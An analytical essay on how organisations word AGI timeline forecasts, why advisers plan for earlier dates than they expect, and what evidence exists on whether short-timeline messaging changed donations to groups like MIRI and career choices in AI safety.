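| "As soon as 2030" | AGI is expected around 2030 | 2030 is about the earliest realistic date |
| "Within the next decade" | AGI by the mid-2030s | Depends on whether "will", "could" or "plausible" comes with it |

"Plausible" sounds stronger than "possible" because it suggests that a reasonable person could believe the claim. But it also fits small probabilities, as in "a slight yet plausible chance", which *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* gives as an example of how people express uncertainty. 80,000 Hours also wrote, in the forum version of its announcement, that something like AGI "will plausibly be developed in the next several years". This sounds firmer because most of Wark's analysts took "will" on its own to mean 100%,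 but "plausibly" removes most of that commitment.

Readers can easily mistake "as soon as" for a central estimate. *The case for AGI by 2030* compares two forecasts by Hassabis, "as soon as 10 years" and the later "probably three to five years away". Taken literally, the first gives his earliest date, while the second gives his likeliest range. If so, his likeliest date was at first more than ten years away, and his forecast moved by more than the five to seven years between the quoted figures.

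"Within the next decade" gives a latest date. Teigen explains that listeners expect the true value to be fairly close to a stated limit, because a speaker who had a very different value in mind would have chosen a more informative limit. A reader may therefore guess the mid-2030s, reasoning that someone who expected AGI in 2029 would have said "within three years". That guess is close to the view 80,000 Hours gave when it adopted this wording in 2026. But AGI is at least as probable by 2035 as by 2030, so if "plausible" described the chance by 2030, "likely" might describe the chance by 2035.

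80,000 Hours wrote in its June 2025 newsletter that there was "a good chance" AGI wouldn't arrive by 2030, and most of Wark's analysts took "good chance" to mean 60% to 80%. A subscriber who read it the same way would infer a 20% to 40% chance of AGI by 2030, a much narrower range than "could" or "plausible" conveys.

Hearing the same phrase from several sources may also raise people's estimates. Teigen describes a study in which two financial analysts each called a profit "rather likely", and participants concluded that it was "quite likely". A student who saw "plausible" in material from both 80,000 Hours and Google DeepMind might infer a higher probability than either intended.

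### A 10% chance or a 40% chance?

In 2026, 80,000 Hours said roughly that its staff thought AGI was more likely to arrive from 2031 to 2035 than by the end of 2030, and that each period had less than a 50% chance. Two very different forecasts could fit that description, and "plausible by 2030" would be a fair summary of either.

Suppose a student starting a degree in autumn 2027 must choose between a two-year master's and a six-year doctorate. The last two rows of the table spread the probability evenly within each period, starting from January 2027.

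| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030 | 10% | 40% |
| AGI from 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 45% |
| Later or never | 70% | 15% |
| AGI before the master's ends in mid-2029 | 6% | 25% |
| AGI before the doctorate ends in mid-2033 | 20% | 63% |

Under forecast A, the student has an 80% chance of finishing the doctorate before AGI arrives, so AGI is only a modest reason to avoid it. Under forecast B, the chance that AGI arrives first is 40 + (2.5 × 9) = 62.5%. The student might still do useful research before graduating, but a plan that depends on having the doctorate would be more likely to fail than succeed. Even with the master's, the student would have only about a 38% chance of working for four years before AGI.

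A group that forecast a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 could call that outcome "plausible", but "unlikely" would also be correct on the IPCC's scale. Kent thought that a 30% chance of something important was highly significant, but that calling it "unlikely" would probably sound much more negative than the writer intended.

The choice of phrase can affect decisions. Teigen describes an experiment in which participants read about a patient considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help recommended it, compared with only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help, although people take both phrases to mean about 30% to 35%. Among those who saw only numbers, 58% recommended the treatment.

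80,000 Hours partly allowed for this by adding that AGI by 2030 was "far from guaranteed". Teigen recommends combining phrases like this, as in "likely, but far from certain". The combination makes the message more balanced, but the student still can't tell whether forecast A or forecast B is closer to the group's view.

### Is vague wording justified?

Vague wording can hide disagreement from the people who write it. Kent's board members approved the same sentence with odds from 20% to 80% in mind, and discovered the difference only because an outsider asked. One defense of "plausible" is that no single number would represent a staff who disagree, but a group whose staff give answers from 10% to 40% can publish that range, which shows readers what the staff think and how much they disagree.

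Another defense is that numbers make a guess look like a calculation. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Teigen gives this objection some support, citing the principle that an estimate should be only as precise as the subject allows, and studies in which people trusted ranges more than single figures in weather and climate forecasts. The objection is a good argument against announcing a 27% chance of AGI by 2030, but a weaker one against "roughly 10% to 40%", which still rules out 2% and 70%.

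The migraine experiment suggests that words convey advice better than numbers, and 80,000 Hours wanted readers to act on the prospect of AGI as well as estimate its date. It could have served both aims by giving a word and a numerical range together. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range beside the word and let authors narrow it when the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". Jenkins and colleagues' results favor putting the number first. A careers group could write, "We give AGI by 2030 roughly a 10% to 40% chance, which is plausible enough to affect your plans." Some readers would still misjudge the probability, as most did in the climate study even when they saw the numbers, but the student choosing between degrees could at least work out what each end of the range would mean.

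## Why some advisers plan for earlier dates than they expect

An adviser who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 can honestly tell someone to prepare for 2030. This planning date can be earlier than the adviser's median date because preparation may do more good if AGI arrives early. Few people would have had time to work on the problem by then, so each person's work would count for more. Writers on the subject use "leverage" to mean how much good an effort does if AGI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that is.

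### The formula

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, written at the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued for working on the scenario in which AGI arrives within 20 years, though he accepted that it was much more likely to come later. One of his two reasons was that people have a better idea of what will help if AGI comes soon. Someone preparing for AGI in three years can assume roughly today's companies and methods, while someone preparing for 2060 has to guess at both.

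The other reason is diminishing returns. Nobody knows whether making AGI safe would take a hundred years of researchers' time or a million. When the difficulty is this uncertain, Cotton-Barratt argues, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done, so each doubling of the total adds the same amount. Going from 10 units of work to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. If *x* is the total work people will have done by the time AGI arrives, one more unit raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/*x*. Multiplying by the scenario's probability *p* gives:

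value of one more unit ∝ *p* ÷ *x*

Suppose early AGI has a 20% chance and would arrive after 10 units of work, while late AGI has a 50% chance and would arrive after 100. One more unit of work on the early scenario is worth 0.20 ÷ 10 = 0.020, compared with 0.50 ÷ 100 = 0.005 for the late one. Work on the early scenario is therefore worth four times as much, even though that scenario is less than half as likely.

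Cotton-Barratt also collected estimates from colleagues. Their median estimates were that AGI within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as AGI 20 to 70 years away, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the late one, and that the late scenario would receive 10 times as much total work. By these figures, work on early AGI was about three times as valuable as work on late AGI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3). But estimates of the last figure ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 work on the late scenario is more valuable.

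The argument's probabilities also reflect when it was made. A ratio of 0.22 means AGI by 2035 could have had at most an 18% chance (0.22 ÷ 1.22). Two years later, six of the eight people in Ord's exercise at the same institute gave it at least 50%. Anyone whose estimate rose that much no longer needed the leverage argument to justify preparing for 2035, because they now expected AGI by then.

### Changing the assumptions

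The answer in the worked example reverses under several plausible changes:

| Assumption | Value of early work | Value of late work |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Early AGI has a 4% chance | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Late AGI arrives after only 20 units of work | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| By waiting, a person can contribute five units instead of one | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Returns don't diminish, so only probability matters | 0.20 | 0.50 |

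The third row could describe a long slump in AI. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *what considerations influence whether i have more influence* suggested that people might then stop thinking about AI safety, or dismiss its advocates as doomsayers. If so, very late AGI could be as neglected as very early AGI.

The fourth row matters for recruitment because training and persuading others can multiply a person's effort. Cotton-Barratt built a second model in which work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when AGI arrives. The larger total of work done before a late AGI then no longer makes today's work less valuable. His colleagues' median estimates made late work about one and a half times as valuable as early work in this model, and he thought the truth lay between the two models.

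Returns may also follow an S-shaped curve, in which the first units of work achieve little and the middle ones a lot. If nothing works until people have done 50 units, an eleventh unit in the early scenario is wasted. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, used such a curve and found that funders who expect AGI soon should occasionally save for a late arrival instead, when success is unlikely at first but a few decades of preparation could raise the odds steeply.

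The simple formula also fails for very early dates. As the total work *x* approaches zero, the value of another unit grows without limit, so the formula implies that everyone should prepare for AGI next week. Nobody could do anything useful by then, so the formula must also account for what a person can achieve in the time available.

### Is early work really worth more?

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept that the earliest world is more neglected and has a higher risk of AI taking over. But they argue that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, and that how good it is also depends on the date. A sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one gives authoritarian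 countries more time to take the lead.

Taylor and MacAskill roughly estimate that the future after a prevented takeover would be 29% (Taylor) or 54% (MacAskill) more valuable if AGI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. Cutting takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1 point in the 2035 case. They think researchers and policymakers who already know the subject could plausibly achieve the larger cut. They conclude that work against takeover has most leverage if AGI is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work most effective toward the early end of that range and funding toward the late end. Other work, such as improving public reasoning, has most leverage if AGI is more than 10 years away, they say, partly because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from that work.

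The authors say they might have found a different date best if they had made their estimates on another day, so their percentages aren't enough to decide anyone's plans. But the argument about the value of the future, which Cotton-Barratt's simple formula leaves out, doesn't depend on those percentages.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early AGI than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that people in AI safety may have gone further and started betting on an early date. As an example of slower work, he describes a book that takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when the option that would be someone's best if they ignored AI timelines takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it is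 still the best about half the time once they account for them.

One commenter agreed with Ord about the uncertainty but thought most people should still focus on short timelines, because early scenarios are riskier and easier to plan for. The commenter added that work aimed at early scenarios usually stays useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late scenarios is less often useful if it comes early. But the commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, so a five-year plan matches that forecast's median date. Someone with Ord's median of 2038 would need a much stronger argument for prioritizing early scenarios to adopt the same plan.

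Another argument for planning early is that people can start preparing for a later date if the early one passes without AGI. One forum post gives the example of 500 people who think AGI is equally likely to arrive in 10 or 20 years. If they all prepare for the early date first and switch after 10 years, each scenario gets 5,000 person-years of work. This assumes that work for the later date can wait 10 years, but building a research field or negotiating a treaty may take all 20.

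In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney weighs these arguments and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of arriving. In Ord's forecast, that date is around 2033, about five years before his median.

Delaney also shows that two people with the same forecast can reasonably choose different planning dates if they disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it unlikely may believe that most of the risk comes from AGI arriving unusually soon, and should plan for an early arrival. But someone who thinks it very likely may see hope mainly if AGI comes late, and should plan for that.

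### A student, an official and a donor

Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a person's ability to help rises over the years while leverage falls, and that the best year to aim for is where the two curves cross. More exactly, if every year is equally likely to be the important one, waiting helps as long as ability multiplied by leverage keeps rising. If leverage falls 20% a year, a student whose ability grows 40% a year can do more good by waiting (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12), but an official whose ability grows 5% a year will do less (1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84).

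The table applies Cotton-Barratt's formula to three people with the same forecast, which has a median date at the end of 2035. All the numbers are invented. Each row gives the units of work that person could contribute, then what those units are worth.

| | AGI by 2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Total work by then | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Value of one unit (percentage points ÷ total work) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
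| Student | 0.2 units: 0.4 | 1 unit: 1.0 | 3 units: 0.9 |
| Mid-career official | 1 unit: 2.0 | 1.2 units: 1.2 | 1.2 units: 0.4 |
| Donor | 0.5 units: 1.0 | 1.4 units: 1.4 | 1.9 units: 0.6 |

The student should prepare for the early 2030s because they could do little before then. If a senior career would let them contribute four units after 2035 instead of three, the late period would score highest (1.2), and the student's planning date would fall after the median. Delaney likewise advises high-school students to focus on longer timelines than people in key government posts, even if both groups have the same forecasts.

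Students who could start useful work immediately face a harder choice. One forum writer considers a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes its holder 40% more effective through 2036. The writer assumes that 15% of the important decisions about AI will come before 2029 and 45% from 2029 through 2036. The student loses 15 points by studying and gains 18 (0.4 × 45), so the degree is narrowly worthwhile. But if work before 2029 has three times the leverage of later work, the loss rises to 45 points. Even 1.2 times the leverage would cancel the benefit, and the writer admits that the weights could be completely wrong.

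In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd advises everyone to plan over at least 5 to 10 years. He again defends spending a year on training, this time for a 20% gain in productivity, and says the gain makes up for the lost year in about four or five years. The calculation used for his 2025 advice gives six years.

The official in the table already has the relevant knowledge and contacts, and so would gain little by waiting. Preparing for AGI by 2030 is the official's best choice, even though the official thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will come later or never. This wouldn't be true for an official in an unrelated department who needed several years to move into AI policy, and whose position would be closer to the student's.

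Donors don't need training, but the organizations they fund need time to hire. The table assumes that only half of the donor's money would be useful by 2030, and that investments would grow in the meantime. Under these assumptions, the early 2030s are the best period to plan for, which agrees with Forethought's view that funding has the most leverage late in the 2-to-10-year range. A donor who plans for those years still has to give some money now, so that there are organizations to spend the rest later.

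Models of how fast funders should spend give different answers. Cook and Corlouer recommended that funders spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, depending mainly on when they expected AGI and how hard they thought safety was. The funders were spending at most 3% at the time. In the simpler model behind *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an earlier AGI date also raises the best spending rate, but never above 5%. Both models treat all donors as a single fund. A small donor who thinks the whole group spends too slowly could reasonably give everything at once, since one person's gifts hardly change the total.

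Donors can also have reasons to hurry that don't depend on AGI. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) argued that money from people influenced by effective altruism would probably go much further in the next few months than in a few years. As the title suggests, this is because Anthropic's staff may become large donors. The argument concerns a limited period when donations do more good, so it would hold even for someone who expected AGI in 2060.

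### Saying that the planning date is not the forecast

Advice based on leverage is honest if the adviser tells people that the planning date is not the expected date. Ideally the adviser gives both dates and explains why they differ, for example by saying, "We think AGI will probably come after 2035, but your experience would matter most if it came sooner, so we suggest preparing for 2030." Without the first clause, most listeners would take 2030 as the forecast.

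Several advisers make clear that planning for an early date does not mean expecting AGI by then. Cotton-Barratt's opening summary calls the early scenarios "relatively unlikely". He also warned that if so much work went into them that people seemed confident AGI was coming soon, the work could look silly when AGI failed to arrive, and make it harder to get attention for the likelier late scenarios. MacAskill and Mia Taylor say that they are comparing leverage and leaving probability aside. Ord publishes his whole probability distribution before advising anyone to hedge, and Delaney describes the planning date as the "30th percentile", which means that AGI will more likely come after it. In his podcast interviews, Todd separates the question of when AGI is likely from the question of which date to plan for, though he gives no probabilities for his three scenarios there.

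The recruitment and career texts do less well:

- 80,000 Hours gave no expected date in its 2025 announcement, so readers couldn't tell whether 2030 was its forecast or an early date worth preparing for.
- Google DeepMind's researchers explained how an early AGI affected their plans, but gave no expected date either.
- The university organizers' strategy treated its deadline mostly as a forecast. It allowed that the forecast might be wrong, which is different from saying that the plan deliberately uses an early date.
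- Critch's remark about ten years came without a forecast from him.

These texts may have been based on good leverage arguments, but readers couldn't check. A planning date that changes with the listener is one sign that an adviser is reasoning from leverage. An adviser who tells a first-year student, a senior official and a donor all to prepare for 2030 is either forecasting AGI in 2030 or ignoring how long each needs to become useful.

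## Whether short-timeline messages changed giving and careers

The best way to learn how much the predicted date of AGI affects giving and career choices would be to send people the same appeal with different dates, chosen at random, and count the donations and fellowship applications that follow. Surveys that ask people why they gave or changed careers are weaker evidence, because people often misjudge what persuaded them. Comparisons of total donations and applications before and after an appeal are weaker still, because much else about AI changed between 2015 and 2026.

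### An experiment that varied the date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a closely related experiment in March 2024, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read a forecast of job losses from "transformative AI". The forecast year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group.

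People who read a forecast with an earlier date were generally no more concerned about job loss than those who read one with a later date. They also gave no more support to job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found that reading any of the forecasts raised concern about unemployment but didn't change views on policy.

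UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The article's opening says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which seems inconsistent with this result and with the abstract. The researchers suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible. Credibility may matter for AGI appeals too. In another study, of 1,200 Americans, credibility and fear were the two main factors that made a message about AI risk raise people's sense of danger.

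The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. The experiment also measured average attitudes among the general public, while AI safety organizations need only a few people to respond strongly. A message that led one reader in 500 to change careers would be a great success for a fellowship, but a group of 610 would contain about one such person.

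### Warnings without a date

Giving a risk an early date is one way to make it feel close, and *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested another. Participants spent about six minutes working with an AI system on a story about their own lives. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of funding cuts. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily routine.

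Compared with reading an expert-written story on the same subject, the exercise made both risks feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It raised support for action by 0.54 for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. As in Menon and Zhang's study, making a risk feel closer didn't reliably change what people wanted done about it. The effect on support for science funding came almost entirely from people who had known little about the subject. If the same is true of AGI, predicted dates will most influence beginners, the people introductory courses and student groups try to reach.

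Other studies tested messages about the danger of AI. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophic risks, according to Neuroscience News. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that people generally remained more worried about immediate harms.

Single arguments seem to have small effects on people's estimates of AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll of Americans who estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated it again. Afterward, 20% gave a higher figure, 15% gave a lower one, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. When the pollsters also showed people counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

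The argument from expert opinion did worst in that poll. One reader suggested this was because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, when the median participant had already estimated 11%. Similarly, an appeal that quotes the 2047 survey forecast could make AGI seem further off to a reader who expects it in 2030, and nearer to one who expects it in 2080.

Studies can also make a message look more persuasive by asking people whether it changed their minds. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that 79% of participants in a pilot said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, compared with only 20% who raised their estimates in the AI Impacts poll. The materials differed, but people may also say they are more concerned because they think the researcher wants to hear it.

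A longer event had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about Soares's book. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 lowered theirs and none raised it.

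Soares, MIRI's president, gave the talk himself, and the study had no control group. The comparison leaves out half of the roughly 180 attendees, and those who stayed to answer may have liked the talk more than those who didn't. The survey had no questions about when people expected AGI, what they planned to do or whether they would donate.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring action. In its survey, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages about AI and chose which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the age group that student organizers recruit from, existential risk ranked fourth of six themes. The survey measured these preferences but not whether anyone signed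 a petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people already in AI safety were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and think this makes those people unusual. If so, the message that is least effective with the public may still bring in most recruits.

### MIRI's fundraising totals

MIRI's fundraisers show what donors actually did. The table leaves out its winter 2015 drive and those of 2018 and 2019.

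| Drive | Amount raised | Donors | AGI date in the appeal | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | 263 | "Sometime this century" | First of two drives that year; no matching |
| Autumn 2016 | $589,248 | 251 | "15 years away, or 150 years" | Only drive that year |
| December 2017 | $2,504,625, including matching | 358 | None | Cryptocurrency boom |
| December 2025 | $1,802,437, or $3,402,437 with matching | About 350 | None | Weak cryptocurrency market, large matching grant, new book and mission |

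The two fundraising drives that raised the most gave no date for AGI, so their totals can't show that naming a near date brings in money. Too much else changed between drives to conclude that dates deter donors.

The small drop from 2015 to 2016 is weak evidence about whether the wording affected giving. The two drives in 2015 together raised about $960,000, so the fall to 2016, when there was only one drive, was steeper than the table shows. But MIRI warned in its 2016 appeal that a few regular donors were giving less than usual, and donations in November and December later made up the drive's $160,000 shortfall against its target.

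The 2017 drive raised more than four times as much as the one before, with only 43% more donors. Much of this money came from people whose cryptocurrency had risen sharply in value. According to MIRI (2018), cryptocurrency made up about 42% of everything MIRI received that year, including $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. Without cryptocurrency, MIRI's income still grew by half, but part of that growth came from Open Philanthropy, whose grant rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million. Without either the cryptocurrency or those grants, income grew by about a fifth.

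This probably understates the growth in support, because some of the cryptocurrency donors would have given anyway. MIRI also had 38% more contributors over the year than in 2016, which a few large gifts can't explain. Some contributors may have heard that AI safety researchers had come to expect AGI sooner. Others may have been impressed by AlphaGo or had more money to give.

MIRI's 2025 appeal set a goal of $6 million and reached 57% of it. MIRI calls this its largest fundraiser ever, but that depends on a $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Without matching, the 2017 drive raised at least $2.2 million, about $400,000 more than the 2025 one, and a dollar bought more then. MIRI also had about as many donors in both years, despite the great increase in public attention to AI in between. (The 2025 count treats all anonymous donors as one person.)

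In its review, MIRI says it had been very unsure how much support to expect after its long break from fundraising and its change of strategy, and that falling cryptocurrency prices may have reduced donations. The review doesn't discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller published that September. The book may have attracted some of the 195 new donors, who gave 38% of the money, but it isn't possible to tell from their number alone why they gave.

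Donors seemed to respond to the matching deadline. About 71% of the direct donations arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on 31 December. MIRI says many donors rallied at the end to secure the full match. Some would have given then anyway, since US donors often give before the tax year ends, but nothing in the timing suggests that they hurried because of AGI.

In early 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave MIRI $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together they gave seven times as much as the drive raised in direct donations. MIRI's income therefore depends heavily on what a few rich people believe about AGI, and they may learn more from private conversations than from a public appeal.

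### Applications and career changes

Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to the MATS fellowship had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. The increase began around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made AI a much more obvious career for people who had never heard of MATS. Industry pay was also high. The median technical employee at OpenAI earned about five times the average computer science PhD stipend.

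MATS also offered more places over time, but that can't explain the whole increase in applications, since its acceptance rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Interest in AI safety has surged in computer science departments too, which suggests that the cause was broader than anything MATS wrote. AI has made applications easier to write, and some employers in the field complain about AI-generated ones, so the number of applications may have grown faster than the number of people who seriously want the work.

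80,000 Hours' turn to AGI in March 2025 is also hard to use as a test, because the group changed its topics and its message about timelines at about the same time. If its audience or the demand for its advice changed afterward, either could be the reason. Its staff expected that the new focus might shrink the audience, so a smaller audience wouldn't show that short timelines had put people off.

Surveys of readers, donors and alumni could help show whether short timelines changed their decisions if they asked about AGI dates. Someone who says that 80,000 Hours or a fellowship changed their career may have responded instead to the argument that AI is dangerous, a friendly adviser or a job offer. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but the program selects people who already want to do that work. Comparing that figure with one for applicants who narrowly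 missed a place would give a better idea of the program's effect.

In one set of interviews, 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety said they were worried about catastrophic risks, wanted to use their experience on something important, and felt a sense of responsibility strengthened by having children or working close to the technology. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. The published summary doesn't list an early AGI date among their motives, though it may have been part of what worried them. Some interviewees also said that job losses in government, nonprofits and large technology companies had left other people looking for work with a purpose.

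### People put off, and people with nowhere to go

Urgent messages can also do harm. The Carnegie Mellon student felt alone for a couple of days after an AI safety retreat, and Elmore has seen people abandon projects because they expected AGI too soon for the work to matter. These accounts don't establish how common such reactions are or how much of the distress comes from the predicted date of AGI. Saphra told Transformer about academics' suspicion of alignment research, but she didn't connect it with AGI dates there.

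Expecting AGI soon can change how people work even if they stay in the field. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel "we can't be standing around writing". They may skip formal papers and outside review, which makes mistakes harder to catch. The same attitude could save time if AGI is that close.

A successful appeal may also attract more people than the field can employ. One organization received 670 applications for a single post. Most of the professionals interviewed had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences, and one had gone through eight selection stages over eight months. If AGI is four years away, eight months is a sixth of the time left. Someone in that position might have done more good by staying in their old job and donating, at least until an offer came.

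### A test that organizations could run

The best evidence on the effect of dates comes from studies of attitudes, and it suggests that earlier dates don't worry the public more. Events and arguments can raise concern about AI risk, especially among newcomers, but the studies don't show how much a date adds to that concern. The evidence on donations and career changes is too weak to say whether short timelines had a large effect, a small one or none. They probably affected at least some people, though, since Kokotajlo publicly tied his financial plans to his AGI forecast.

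An organization with a large mailing list could find out more without misleading anyone. Suppose its staff give AGI a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. It could send each subscriber one of three invitations, chosen at random and otherwise identical:

- The first gives no date.
- The second says that AGI could arrive by 2030.
- The third gives both probabilities.

All three messages would be honest. The organization should publish its plan beforehand and count completed applications rather than clicks or expressions of interest, which take almost no effort. It should also ask a sample of readers what chance of AGI by 2030 they inferred from the message. A year later, it could ask everyone who applied what they were doing, whether they had left a job or degree, and whether they regretted it.

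If 2% of readers normally apply, the list would need about 42,000 people, in three groups of 14,000, to reliably detect a rise to 2.5%. Career changes are harder to study because they are rarer. If one reader in 1,000 changes career, detecting a 25% increase would take about 280,000 people per group. Organizations could pool their results, or use applications as an imperfect early sign of career changes.

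A fundraiser could run the same experiment but should compare the number of donors as well as the money raised. MIRI's drives typically have a few hundred donors, so one gift of $500,000 could make whichever message that donor received look far better than the others. A charity of MIRI's size would need to repeat the test over several years or run it jointly with other charities.

The most useful comparison would be between the message that AGI "could arrive by 2030" and the one that gives probabilities. If the first brings in many more people, organizations have a reason to keep their forecasts vague, and readers should be more careful with such phrases. If the two do equally well, organizations could publish their probabilities without losing donors or recruits.
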